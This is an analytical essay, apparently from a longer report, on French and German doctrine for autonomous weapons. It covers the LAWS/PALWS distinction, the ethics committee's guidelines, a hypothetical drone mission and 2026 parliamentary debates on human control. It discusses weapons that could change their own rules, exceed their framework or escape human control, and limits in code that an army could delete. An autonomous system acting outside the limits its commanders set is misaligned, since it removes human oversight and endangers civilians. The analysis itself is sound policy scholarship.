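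A simple weapon that searches for targets is also hard to classify as either automated or a PALWS. The British captain's radar-hunting drone has one main sensor and one main reaction, like a mine, but it patrols a hundred square kilometres. Jeangène Vilmer would probably call it a PALWS, since his list of existing weapons that could belong to the class includes loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2. The list also includes American bombs that work together in flight and the drone warship Sea Hunter. His emphasis on learning does not quite match the committee's text, whose robotics definition does not require a machine to learn. The committee would prefer that weapons not learn during missions at all.

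### Rules that the weapon changes for itself

The committee drew its line at self-changing rules because a weapon that can change its own rules may depart from its orders. Many campaigners instead draw the line at the decision to fire. When a commander assigns a task to a partially autonomous system (PALWS), she knows what rules it will follow and can take them into account in her assessment. If it then hits the wrong target, investigators can compare the strike with the order. A fully autonomous system (LAWS) could go beyond its assigned area, time limit or mission, and her assessment would then no longer describe what the weapon was going to do. The doctrine centre's definition is more extreme, describing a fully autonomous system as one that is not subordinate to the chain of command and that nobody can control or switch off.

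In paragraph 118, the committee writes that PALWS may carry machine-learning software that can change their own rules, or those of other PALWS, during a mission. Taken alone, that sounds like the definition of LAWS. The two passages are consistent only if some rules lie inside the framework of use and others make up the framework. A drone might change a rule inside the framework by adjusting its search pattern to the wind. It may not enlarge the search area or add a type of target, because the commander sets those. On this reading, a weapon is unacceptable if it can change rules beyond the framework, but one that changes only rules within it can still count as a PALWS.

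That works well for a boundary on a map, because software can check the drone's position against it, but badly for a type of target. If a drone hunting rocket launchers learns in flight to accept a poorer match, it may start attacking lorries, although its order is still to attack rocket launchers. The committee knew that learning during a mission could produce unwanted behaviour outside the intended framework. It preferred learning to take place off-line, where people can check the data and the changes to the system. Guideline G9 calls for clear conditions on any learning in flight, but the committee left others to write them.

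### Four grounds for refusing LAWS

The committee considered France's renunciation of LAWS "unquestionably sound". Its first reason was the chain of command. French soldiers must obey their superiors and are responsible for carrying out their missions, while commanders bear full responsibility for the orders they give. A weapon that could replace its orders with its own would break this arrangement, because it would not be obeying a superior and no commander would have given the order it followed.

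The constitutional ground is peculiar to France. The constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and places the armed forces at the government's disposal. The Constitutional Council, which rules on whether laws are constitutional, derived from these provisions a requirement that the government be free to use the armed forces. It did so in cases about soldiers' rights, not weapons. In *Decision no. 2014-432 QPC of 28 November 2014*, the Council considered a law that barred professional soldiers from local elected office. It held that elected office must not interfere with the government's freedom to use its forces, but struck down the bar on serving as a municipal councillor because it was too broad. In *Décision n° 2014-450 QPC du 27 février 2015*, it named the principle (*nécessaire libre disposition de la force armée*) and upheld a disciplinary punishment that can restrict a soldier's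 movements for up to sixty days.

The ethics committee extended the principle from soldiers to machines. It requires that ministers be able to send armed force where they decide, and they would lose that control over a weapon that set its own mission. The analogy is good, but neither ruling tested it, and the example of the municipal councillors shows that the principle does not override every competing claim. The principle protects the government's authority, not the people under attack, so a weapon that killed civilians exactly as ordered would satisfy it.

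The committee's third objection is that LAWS would give no assurance of complying with humanitarian law. It gives the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Even soldiers do not always respond to this situation in the same way. The right decision depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings, so it would be extremely hard to program. The example is convincing, but a weapon with fixed rules would handle the situation no better. It is therefore a reason to keep every autonomous weapon, not only LAWS, away from places where such a choice might arise.

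The fourth ground is military ethics, meaning honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force. The members feared that giving a machine the task of opening fire could cause an identity crisis in the armed forces, or even a collapse of cohesion. Yet they also found that assigning functions to PALWS, including opening fire, is not in itself contrary to a soldier's honour. The difference must lie in the commander's decision beforehand. In the committee's view, a soldier who sets the limits and answers for them still controls the use of force, even if software determines when to fire.

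The government had already renounced the use of LAWS when the committee wrote. Principle P3 extends this to their manufacture and export, but under P4 France should continue research, partly so that it can defend itself if an enemy state or a terrorist group uses such weapons. The committee wanted strict controls on this research to prevent a gradual slide towards weapons that could escape human control.

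### Conditions for using PALWS

The committee saw military reasons for having PALWS. Hypersonic missiles and swarms of small armed drones may leave defenders too little time to react, and a machine can watch a large area for longer than a crew can. Under Principle P6, any future ban on LAWS, in French or international law, should therefore exclude PALWS, so long as humans remain in command and the constitutional principle, the chain of command and humanitarian law are respected. This is a negotiating position as well as an ethical one, and it matters for talks such as the UN conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, according to Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026).

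Under Principle P2, human responsibility for the design, deployment and use of autonomy in weapons must not be breached, whether or not the weapon is described as autonomous. The committee reasons that a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) is a thing, so responsibility cannot be attributed to it. Under Principle P5, the distinction between PALWS and fully autonomous weapons (LAWS) must not depend solely on people using a weapon properly, but must also rest on safeguards.

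The committee groups the conditions for building and using PALWS under five headings, the "5 Cs":

- Command: the forces maintain a chain of responsibility, command and internal control.
- Risk control: officials analyse the risks from the first statement of military need, validate the weapon before it enters service and collect reports on its use afterwards.
- Compliance: lawyers carry out the Article 36 review during preparation, production and operational use, and repeat it when a change in the weapon's functions could undermine their earlier conclusion.
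- Competence: everyone from new recruits to theatre commanders receives training, including on the danger of trusting a machine blindly.
- Confidence: engineers "qualify" the critical functions, which means proving that they perform as specified, and France keeps control of the technology behind them.

An appendix lists questions for the legal review. Should the system be able to open fire without human intervention, and if so, on enemies or on enemy systems? Up to what point can the chain of command cancel its action? What must it do when it is uncertain about the target or about collateral damage? The committee left the answers to each weapon's reviewers. It did not adopt the Red Cross's rule against autonomous weapons aimed at people, or its rule limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

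### One mission under the guidelines

Suppose rocket launchers on a plateau are firing on a French base. A colonel has two loitering drones that can recognise launchers from camera images and attack them. Both drones have a radio link to his headquarters and are classed as partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS).

Much of the work of assigning responsibility should have been done long before the mission. Guideline G11 calls for a formal chain of responsibility covering the weapon's definition, design, development, qualification and use, so that each party knows what it answers for. The committee describes this as a map of the people involved, which does not try to predict what a court might decide after an incident. The colonel's operation order adds the chain of responsibility for opening fire on this mission.

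Under G6 the colonel must give the drones a framework of use. He names rocket launchers as the only targets and sets an area of eight kilometres by five and a period of ninety minutes from 14:00. Reconnaissance shows one inhabited farm, so he forbids any strike within 500 metres of it. He decides that these limits keep the risk to civilians acceptable and launches the drones.

At 14:20 the first drone finds a launcher and destroys it. Nobody approved the strike, and the guidelines did not require anyone to. The committee accepts that human control may consist of supervising high-level goals, provided soldiers have enough information to follow the mission and take over when necessary. G5 does require command to evaluate the consequences of the strike afterwards. Before diving, the first drone located another launcher and passed the task to the second drone. G8 allows this because the target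 lies within the original framework.

At 14:40 the second drone's camera picks up an anti-aircraft vehicle driving onto the plateau, with a French rescue helicopter ten minutes away. The vehicle is not on the target list, and the drone may not attack it because G5 lets only the chain of command change the targets of a mission in progress. Under G7, headquarters must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework. The English version of G7 applies "in any urgent operational situation". In French, the Defence Ethics Committee wrote *quelle que soit l'urgence* ("however urgent the situation"), which makes it clearer that urgency does not remove the need for validation.

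The colonel checks the surroundings and wants to add the vehicle. Under G18, command can change a mission, but changing a weapon's field of employment requires a regulated technical and operational process. If engineers have qualified the drone's software to recognise this type of vehicle, adding it is a change of mission, and he can give the order in seconds. If they have qualified it only on rocket launchers, he would presumably be changing the field of employment. He couldn't complete that process in ten minutes, so he would have to warn off the helicopter or find another weapon.

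If jamming cuts the link before he can answer, nobody can validate a new framework, so the drone has to keep to the old one, even if the helicopter crew would want otherwise. Under the doctrine centre's description, a semi-autonomous system that unintentionally loses contact must also comply strictly with the last framework it received, which may require it to return or stand by. G17 calls for mechanisms that keep the weapon's use under human control. The committee suggests constant communication, tracking, a way to abort the mission, and self-destruction if the link fails. It requires emergency deactivation only "if necessary".

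If the second drone instead mistook a farm tractor for a launcher and killed the driver, investigators could start from the map of responsibilities, under which the colonel would answer for the framework and the engineers for the recognition software. The committee expected such inquiries to be hard. Discussing automatic guns on ships, it asked whether the people who chose to use such a system had known about the potential error, and whether anyone had documented the risk during design.

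Criminal liability would be a separate question. French soldiers have no immunity for war crimes, and the committee reproduces the relevant articles of the Penal Code and the Rome Statute. Under Article 121-3 of the Penal Code, some negligence can be a crime where a statute provides for it. People who helped create the situation that led to the harm, but did not directly cause it, can be liable if they deliberately broke a safety rule or exposed others to a particularly serious risk they must have been aware of. An engineer who hid a failed test might be liable, though it is uncertain how a court would apply the article to a strike in war. Prosecutors could not charge the state itself, which the code exempts from criminal liability.

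### How firm is the line?

As the mission shows, the committee lets a commander hand over the whole sequence from identifying a target to engaging it, provided he has assessed the situation and set limits. The committee gives no maximum area or duration and doesn't say how old the assessment may be when the weapon fires. In practice, an acceptable French weapon could therefore do everything the captain's drone does. France and Britain differ more in how they describe what they forbid than in what they allow a weapon to do.

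The distinction is weakest in paragraph 55, where the committee writes that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage and might "be an acceptable option to military command". The specifications include the limits of space, time and mission that separate PALWS from LAWS, so a hostile reader could take this as permission to cross that line in such cases.

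The committee's next sentence supports a better reading. The committee writes that the dividing line must *therefore* rest on technical or organisational safeguards that prevent failures, misuse and the surrender of human prerogatives. It seems to be arguing that officers under pressure will sometimes want to override the limits, so the limits cannot depend on officers' restraint alone. If a drone physically cannot leave its assigned area, for example, a commander who is tempted to send it further cannot do so. Even so, the committee could have added that nobody may override the specifications, but it did not.

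The line then depends on the safeguards, which are loosely worded. The English version of the committee's P5 calls for "technical *and* organisational" safeguards, but the French version has *ou* ("or"), so an organisational safeguard alone could be enough. That might be no more than a rule that two different channels must confirm an order, which a headquarters could quickly suspend. The definition of PALWS is stricter, because it demands technical safeguards or built-in characteristics. Paragraph 67 has a similar discrepancy. In English, PALWS are acceptable because their autonomy is limited *and* the chain of command controls their use. In French, either reason is enough, which suggests that close control by command could make up for a great deal of autonomy in the weapon.

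Despite these gaps, the French approach has an advantage over the British one, which depends heavily on the orders a weapon is given. The committee wanted the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons to rest partly on features of the weapon itself, which engineers can test. A ban on manufacture and export needs such a distinction, because an export official can examine a weapon's software but cannot know what orders a foreign buyer will give it.

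### Is the banned class empty?

Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged the objection that France, by rejecting a class of weapons that no army was seriously considering, might be legitimising the more realistic class of PALWS. He called this "a legitimate concern". He strengthened the objection elsewhere in the article, where he wrote that nobody wants a fully autonomous weapon because its unpredictability would make it militarily useless.

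He answered that the committee had not set out to legitimise anything. Armies add autonomy by degrees, but people tend to assume that a weapon is either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all. A debate about full autonomy therefore leaves out the weapons armies are likely to buy. Naming a category of partially autonomous weapons draws attention to them, and their legitimacy then depends on the committee's criteria. He also argued that the number of people involved makes responsibility harder to establish but not impossible, as when an aircraft crashes on autopilot.

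This is a good defence of the category of PALWS, but it leaves the charge against the ban largely unanswered. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) reports that by November 2026 military autonomy already existed at every stage from observation to the selection and striking of targets. Weapons that do these things within set limits are PALWS, so the refusal of LAWS does not cover them. It would still cover a weapon that retrained itself in flight and widened its own list of targets. At present, though, the refusal mainly rules out future weapons, and it is the conditions on PALWS that could restrain those in service.

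The narrow definition can also mislead people about how much France has given up. *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation, described the approach as in line with campaigners' calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But the Stop Killer Robots campaign favours a much wider definition of these weapons, according to a footnote in the committee's text taken from the parliamentary report.

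Even Jeangène Vilmer's *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022) departs from the committee's vocabulary. It defines LAWS as weapons that choose and engage targets alone in a changing environment, which he calls the most widely accepted working definition. He opposes a preventive ban on LAWS in this wider sense and proposes a code of conduct for using them. Armies would use them only against objects that are military by nature, and only in settings such as the open sea, where civilians are unlikely to be present. A weapon that met something unforeseen could stop and query its human commanders. The committee's guidelines contain a version of this last rule, but they do not restrict PALWS to particular types of target or keep them out of towns.

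## France: from the committee's opinion to government policy

The Defence Ethics Committee can only advise, so its distinction between LAWS and PALWS does not commit the French state unless a minister takes it up. The government already had a position when the committee reported. On 5 April 2019 the minister of the armed forces, Florence Parly, gave a speech on military AI at Saclay, a research centre near Paris. She refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control (*Intelligence artificielle et défense*, 2019). She also promised that "Terminator" would not parade down the Champs-Élysées on 14 July. The chair of the National Assembly's defence committee was still quoting that line a year later (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 72*, 2020).

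Few weapons escape all human control. If a commander has chosen a drone's type of target and its search area, the drone is under some control, even if nobody can recall it. So Parly's refusal of weapons that escape all human control probably did not cover such a drone.

An MP asked the Ministère des Armées to support a pre-emptive treaty ban on autonomous weapons, as France had supported bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and to propose a national law as well. In its written answer of March 2019, published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry did not want treaty negotiations to open immediately. It pointed to the benefits of military AI, such as a lower risk of collateral damage, and objected to people who reduced the subject to LAWS. Its AI task force took the same line in a report the ministry published in September 2019, which included a section on how "killer robots"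 had monopolised ethical thinking. The report's guiding principles for military AI included freedom of action, compatibility with allied forces, and AI that is trustworthy, controlled and responsible.

Two MPs, de Ganay and Gouttefarde, then spent several months on the question. In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (July 2020), they concluded that fully autonomous weapons had no operational value for French forces, but that weapons more autonomous than existing ones were coming. They blamed much of the controversy on a confusion between autonomy and automation, using "automation" to mean action programmed in advance.

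They defined LAWS more broadly than the ethics committee did nine months later, but still held that none existed yet. That was debatable even then, because some loitering munitions could already find and strike a radar by themselves. In June 2025 FMES (2025), a French institute for strategic studies, remarked that it had become difficult to say that no LAWS existed.

### How the ministry received the 2021 opinion

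The ministry's first reaction to the committee's opinion used some of the committee's own language. ActuIA reported that the ministry condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework first set. This is only half of the committee's definition of a LAWS, which also requires that the weapon be able to act without command having assessed the situation. By leaving out that condition, the ministry condemned a slightly larger class of weapons than the committee had, although it may only have been keeping a press statement short. Parly was to comment in full once her departments had absorbed the conclusions.

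The clearest evidence that the government adopted the committee's terms comes from parliament. Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist MP, wrote in June 2026 that the committee's 2021 opinion forms the basis of current French doctrine on LAWS. His main opponent in that debate, Constance Le Grip of President Macron's party, argued that France needed no new doctrine because the committee's two opinions on autonomy and AI had already "formalised" one.

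The two MPs disagreed about a great deal, so their agreement on this point carries some weight. But neither cited a decree, instruction or directive that adopts the committee's definitions. If French doctrine consists of two advisory opinions, French officers have no binding equivalent of Britain's JSP 936, which sets out what British officers must do.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces has an internal instruction on AI, dated 18 January 2024, which applies to all its services and departments. In the ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the committee said the instruction's purpose was to accelerate the use of AI in defence, but did not connect it with the line between LAWS and PALWS. On 1 May 2024 the ministry set up an agency, AMIAD, to keep military AI under French control.

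### Software that advises the commander

The committee left decision-support systems out of its 2021 opinion but covered them in its opinion of 14 January 2025 on military AI as a whole. One example in the 2025 opinion is DeMAIA, which AMIAD presented at an arms fair in 2024. DeMAIA monitors images from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle. It draws a red rectangle around any person or equipment it detects, up to three kilometres away, and the crew then decides what to do.

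Three entries in the committee's list of possible uses go beyond advice: planning support "or even planning decision-making", targeting support "or even targeting", and combat decision support "or even combat decision-making". All the examples under these headings are of software that assists people, so it is unclear what the committee meant by the "or even" phrases.

The opinion is more definite about the human role. People must evaluate the risks and decide whether to accept them. An operator or commander must be free to depart from the software's result because of her own assessment, experience, intuition or a conversation with her staff. The committee considers doubts about the result legitimate, and a commander who has them should check "whenever possible". Soldiers must also learn to recognise when an AI function has failed or an enemy has compromised it, and keep the skills to fight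 without it.

The committee wants the ministry to define in advance what manufacturers, annotators (who label the images from which such software learns), programmers, users, supervisors and decision-makers are each responsible for. It also wants clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions the software performs. Suppose a Griffon crew is under fire and DeMAIA marks three figures at the edge of a wood, but the vehicle commander suspects that they are farmers. The committee believes that she may hold her fire and that her superiors should respect her doubt. If she fires and they turn out to be farmers, none of the responsibility falls on the software. She would presumably answer for opening fire, and the ministry could ask the annotators whether they had labelled farmers as soldiers. The committee does not say how to weigh one failing against the other.

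A commander's freedom to disagree is only useful if she has time to use it. The committee wants decision-support tools to be robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when a commander is overloaded, which is also when she is least able to check them. It sets no minimum time for review. In July 2026 Aurélien Saintoul, an MP from the left-wing party La France insoumise, cited an article by the Israeli researcher Ori Schwarz (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026). According to the article, Israeli forces sometimes approved a strike proposed by targeting software in twenty seconds. A Green MP, Jean-Louis Roumégas, added that checks disappear when commanders demand a high rate of strikes. The committee's rules would not prevent either problem unless headquarters also limited the pace of strikes.

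Saintoul objected mainly to the sixth guideline of the 2025 opinion, under which AI should, where appropriate, let command "and its delegates" adjust how far certain functions are automated. The committee was thinking of situations such as a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than a crew can handle. Saintoul thought the guideline broke with the 2021 opinion, which he said had excluded autonomy, and opened the way to what some weapons engineers call "autonomy contracts". In his view, these contracts raise problems very close to those of LAWS.

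Pribetich answered that the second opinion continued the first, and he was mostly right, because in 2021 the committee had already allowed commanders to assign critical functions to a weapon. But it had also set limits of time and space and required headquarters to validate any new framework. The sixth guideline mentions neither condition, and a "delegate" could be quite junior. Elsewhere in the 2025 opinion, the committee insists that the forces use AI only for defined purposes for which they have tested it, but this only partly makes up for the missing conditions. The safest reading is that the 2021 conditions still apply to weapons, though the committee should have said so.

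### A line that is easy to cross

On 5 May 2026 Pribetich and his Socialist colleagues proposed a resolution in favour of a binding treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would require effective human control over the others from design to use. Six weeks later Pribetich argued for the resolution to the Assembly's European affairs committee in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (report no. 2939, 2026).

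In the report he calls the distinction between LAWS and PALWS too formal. He argues that once a government or a treaty fixes a threshold, states have a reason to build weapons that stay just below it and to keep the means to cross it quickly. In a war, he says, they would be sure to cross it. He compares this, with reservations, to thresholds in nuclear agreements.

Software confines the captain's radar-hunting drone to a square of ten kilometres and to one type of target. A peacetime inspector would find both limits in place and could approve the drone as a PALWS. But if the limits are lines of code, the army that wrote them might be able to delete them in an afternoon. The ethics committee had tried to deal with part of this problem by requiring safeguards, so that the limits would not depend on an officer's restraint. Those safeguards offer little protection if the government itself decides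 to remove them.

This is a serious objection, but it also applies to the treaty that Pribetich wants. He would judge a weapon by whether human control over it is real and identifiable. Outsiders would find that even harder to verify than a limit in software, because it depends on what people do during an operation. He accepts that diplomats still have to define such control. They would need to consider how predictable the weapon is, how much the operator knows, whether she can interrupt it, and how long she has.

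Le Grip, by contrast, worried that the resolution would cover too many weapons. Pribetich's draft used the UN expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Le Grip pointed out that this definition covered missile defences and targeting aids that French forces were already using or developing. With Pribetich's support, the committee added a sentence excluding PALWS, which it described as systems with autonomous functions "under human control".

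The amended definition is awkward to apply. A loitering drone that finds and strikes a rocket launcher inside a set area meets the UN definition, but it is also the kind of weapon the ethics committee created the PALWS category to cover. Whether the resolution condemns such a drone depends on the meaning of "under human control", which the resolution does not define.

The MPs also argued about where to negotiate. Le Grip wanted to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because it includes the states that are developing autonomous weapons, whereas a treaty among like-minded states would bind only those that signed. Pribetich replied that thirteen years of talks there had produced no negotiations, since these can open only if every state agrees. Saintoul called the French insistence on the Convention hypocritical, saying everyone knew that Russia would block progress. For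 the far-right Rassemblement national, Jordan Guitton supported human control but wanted French diplomats rather than the European Union to lead.

The committee adopted the resolution after removing two passages that would have involved the EU institutions. It kept a call for a separate conference of willing states and rejected Le Grip's proposal to say that regulation should cover the uses of military AI but not research. The original draft had invited the government and the EU to establish a doctrine on autonomy in weapons. The committee replaced this with a request for a "public and transparent clarification" of the French position.

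The foreign affairs committee adopted the text on 15 July 2026 with no votes against. It added references to the 2025 opinion and to the Paris Declaration, which France had signed in February 2025, and restricted the title to *lethal* autonomous weapons. Pribetich explained in *Amendement n° AE20* (2026) that a wider title might cover support equipment that harms nobody. Alain David, who chaired the meeting, told members that the resolution would become final unless someone requested a full Assembly debate within fifteen clear days of its publication. Even a final resolution does not bind the government, and Pribetich presented it as guidance for the executive. The resolution asks the government to press for negotiations to open at the Convention's conference in November 2026, where the member states were also due to decide whether to renew the expert group's mandate.

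### Who takes the final decision to fire?

Pribetich writes in his report that France can accept PALWS if they operate within a strictly defined framework and the final decision to engage remains with a human. This does not obviously match the ethics committee's position in 2021, which allowed a commander to assign engagement itself to the weapon, within limits.

The two accounts agree if the "final decision" is the captain's 05:30 order to launch, which covered one type of radar in one area for two hours. They conflict if somebody must still decide at 06:10, when the drone has picked up a signal and is about to dive.

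Pribetich seems to mean the later moment. He says that France rejects weapons able to change their own framework of use *or* to act without human validation, whereas the committee joined its two conditions with "and". Under his wording, France could reject the captain's drone, since nobody validates the particular strike. He also worries about weapons that engage a target without a human assessment "at the relevant moment". During the debate he used a guided missile as his example of a PALWS. Such a missile steers itself towards a target that somebody has already chosen, so a human has clearly taken the decision. The committee's category also includes weapons that find the target themselves, and for those it is much harder to say whether a human has taken the decision.

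Other accounts of French policy are closer to his. Saintoul told the European affairs committee that French doctrine guarantees a "human in the loop" for every weapon system. If he was using the phrase in its usual sense, a person would have to choose each target. In a June 2025 infographic on land warfare, FMES (2025) described human intervention as "essential" in PALWS but did not say when it must occur.

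Le Grip gave the most detailed description of France's negotiating position, and it supports the committee's version. Pribetich's draft called for "effective" human control over any decision to use lethal force, and Le Grip proposed an amendment to replace "effective" with "appropriate". In the attached note, she explained that France had defended appropriate control in the UN expert group for several years. The degree and timing of this control depend on the weapon, the mission and the context. It includes work done well before an attack, such as checking data, evaluating the system and setting limits of time and space. She wrote that stricter control at that stage allows greater autonomy later.

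Pribetich did not dispute her account of the French position, but he objected to the standard itself because he thought "appropriate" control would mean losing some control of the weapon. In his view, control is effective when a person understands the system and its limits well enough, can monitor it and detect its errors, has the time and means to intervene, and has the power to change or stop what it does. He pointed out that the EU's AI Act already requires effective human oversight of some high-risk systems. The Act does not apply to military AI, however, an exemption the ethics committee had welcomed in its 2025 opinion. The MPs rejected Le Grip's amendment and kept "effective".

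The captain's drone would fail Pribetich's test because it has no radio link and she cannot stop it after launch. It could pass the test that Le Grip described if the captain set tight limits and the engineers had done their work.

The French state's own commitments fit Le Grip's description better. In the Paris Declaration, the government pledged not to use lethal autonomous weapons that operate outside human control and a responsible chain of command, but it did not promise that a person would approve each strike. The ethics committee's 2025 opinion, though only advisory, also supports that description, since it expects command to vary the level of delegation with the intensity of the fighting. On this evidence, a French commander may take the last human decision at launch.

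This evidence is limited because Le Grip is an MP, not a minister. Her description of the negotiating position is credible, but it is not an instruction to the armed forces. Roumégas complained in July that the doctrine remained unclear on this kind of case, where the degree of automation varies with circumstances. The clarification that the resolution requests would therefore be useful in practice. An officer who has read only that the final decision stays human might refuse to launch the captain's drone, while a colleague who has read the 2021 opinion might launch it, and both could believe they were following French policy.

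## Germany: human control without a human action for every shot

Under the German defence ministry's AI concept, in force since 9 April 2026, human control does not require a human action every time a weapon fires. French MPs argued that summer over whether somebody must still make a decision when a weapon is about to strike.

### Pledges without a published policy

Earlier German governments had promised to work for a ban on weapons beyond human control, but they did not explain what control involved. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Munich university of the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), described this problem in a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. Three coalition agreements in a row had rejected such weapons, yet Germany had no published policy on autonomy in its own weapons. In his view, the lack of a policy made it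 harder to talk to campaigners, whose worries were partly well founded, and to develop, test and buy weapons with allies. He also thought a clear position would give Germany more influence at the UN.

Researchers had already been asking for such a text. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), writing for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), argued that a government seeking an international ban should first spell out what "human control" means, for example in a defence ministry strategy. SWP (2021) still thought Germany could do more to put the principle into practice at home and abroad. By then, the lack of agreed rules was affecting joint European arms projects and cooperation within NATO.

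In an April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, Germany (2025) outlined a "framework of human control" and said that no weapon can comply with humanitarian law without an effective one. The framework consists of technically possible steps to set clear boundaries for a system's algorithm, and it requires "an element of judgment" as well as technical control. The captain's search area and two-hour limit for her radar-hunting drone would be such boundaries. Germany did not specify who must exercise the judgement, or when.

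### An AI concept for the whole ministry

The policy that researchers had wanted is now part of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), numbered K-9000/102, from Germany's Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg). On 29 May, Table.Briefings presented the document to subscribers in *AI guidelines* (2026) as the result of several years' work. The ministry later released a public version, and the defence blog Augen geradeaus! posted a copy, the BMVg's *K-9000/102* (2026), in August.

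The public version of the concept is "largely" based on a classified one. Just before the concept took effect, the government told parliament that it ran to 46 pages plus annexes and included a roadmap for the necessary work. In the public version, the annexes begin on page 37 and no chapter contains a roadmap. Different page layouts may explain some of the difference in length, but outsiders cannot rule out that a missing passage qualifies the public text on weapons.

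K-9000/102 covers all AI in the ministry and the Bundeswehr, from office software to weapons, including systems that only support decisions. Its scope is close to that of Britain's JSP 936. The head of the ministry's innovation and cyber department approved it, and the ministry can amend it without asking parliament. Much of it is a framework for more detailed rules, such as a regulation on managing AI risks that is still to follow.

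The BMVg wants officials to apply the concept so that it enables responsible use of AI and does not substantially restrict or delay it. They must weigh the risks of using a system against the risks of doing without it, such as being inferior to an enemy. Prohibitions are a last resort. Britain's JSP 936 has a similar method of weighing risks, but the German ministry is more open about wanting speed.

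### What footnote 11 leaves out

The ministry defines LAWS in a footnote, in wording agreed with the Foreign Office. A LAWS is a weapon primarily intended to use lethal force "against persons alone". It must also do all of the following without any human influence or control: perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it. The definition joins these conditions with "and", so a weapon that fails any one of them is not a LAWS.

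Whoever commissions a weapon decides its primary purpose. If the ministry commissions a drone to destroy lorries, that remains its primary purpose even when the drone's software recognises soldiers on foot just as well. The UN expert group's test, by contrast, is based on what a system can do.

The restriction to persons excludes far more weapons. The captain's drone attacks radars, so it could never be a LAWS in the German sense, however freely it moved and however many operators were beside the antenna. The restriction also excludes a drone that attacks tanks, although it kills their crews. The Red Cross wants to ban every autonomous weapon aimed at people, but the footnote's other conditions exclude most of those weapons from the German definition.

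The phrase "without any human influence" is ambiguous. Read broadly, "human influence" includes everything people do to shape the weapon's behaviour, such as programming it and ordering its launch. No weapon could then qualify, because somebody always builds it and switches it on. On a narrower reading, the phrase refers only to the period in which the weapon is perceiving, deciding and acting. The captain's drone would qualify on this reading, since nobody can reach it after 05:30. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, but the ministry does not confirm it.

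The requirement to learn is the most restrictive. An automatic gun could be designed to kill every person who enters a strip of land along a border, with nobody supervising it. Under the footnote, it would be a LAWS only if it learned from what it had done, so a gun with fixed software is excluded.

The BMVg's software rules make a learning weapon unlikely. Developers must in principle keep machine learning separate from operational use, on different platforms and with approval steps in between, so that systems do not enter undefined states. They may update a system during a mission, but only after validating the new version. These sensible precautions partly address the French ethics committee's concern about weapons that rewrite their own rules. They also mean that a weapon matching the German definition of a LAWS would break several other German rules.

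The phrase "acts rationally" adds another difficulty. Elsewhere in the concept, the ministry warns that words such as "understand", "learn" and "think" are only shorthand for data processing and should not mislead readers about what AI can do. An engineer can test whether a drone recognises a radar, but it is much less clear how she would test whether it had acted rationally, and the ministry offers no criterion.

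Other German definitions are far wider. In evidence to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2019, Sauer called a weapon "fully autonomous" if it completes the whole targeting cycle without human control once somebody has activated it. The cycle runs from finding and tracking a target to selecting it, engaging it and assessing the result. His definition does not depend on the weapon's purpose, the type of victim or whether the weapon learns. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, reports a similar majority view, that a LAWS, once activated, searches for, selects and attacks targets without a person directly steering or confirming each attack. On that view, the captain's drone and the border gun are both LAWS.

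The footnote is attached to a sentence in which the ministry complains that public debate often wrongly equates the Bundeswehr's AI with LAWS. A narrow definition supports that complaint because it excludes nearly all military AI. But it causes confusion abroad, because Germany takes part in talks on regulating or outlawing LAWS where other delegations use the abbreviation for a much larger class of weapons. Even the French committee's narrow definition of LAWS includes weapons that attack ships or vehicles.

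### Control without interaction

K-9000/102 restricts lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by requiring that every weapon stay under human control. Its main chapters do not ban owning LAWS outright. The defence ministry takes its formula, context-appropriate human judgement and control, from the Paris Declaration, which Germany endorsed in February 2025. It adds that human control is "not to be equated with human interaction".

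The ministry does not define interaction, but the next sentence places it in the selection and attack of targets. Approving a shot, choosing between two targets on a screen and calling off an attack would all be interactions. Control also includes what people did beforehand, such as testing the software and setting the search area. In this sense the captain controls her drone at 06:11, even though she does nothing then.

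Human interaction is still supposed to take place "whenever possible". This is a stronger default than the British sentence of 2022, which treats live supervision as one option among several. Its strength depends on what makes interaction impossible. Sometimes circumstances do, since incoming missiles may leave a crew four seconds to respond and jamming may cut a drone's radio link. But the Bundeswehr could also buy a drone with no radio link because it is cheaper, which would make interaction after launch impossible on every mission. For the default to mean much, it has to apply when officials choose the design as well as when soldiers use the weapon. The ministry does not address this.

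How much human interaction a weapon needs depends on the operation. Less may be necessary in air combat or at sea, which the ministry describes as far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in cities. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it depends on the absence of civilians, which neither air nor sea guarantees. Ferries cross the Baltic, airliners fly near war zones, and a drone shot down over a town falls on that town. An officer should therefore consider who is nearby and not rely on the label "air" or "sea".

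The ministry writes that human interaction with a weapon may need to be greater in cities than at sea, but it does not require a person to approve each attack in a city. A commander could comply by using two operators where one would be enough at sea, or by watching the weapon more closely.

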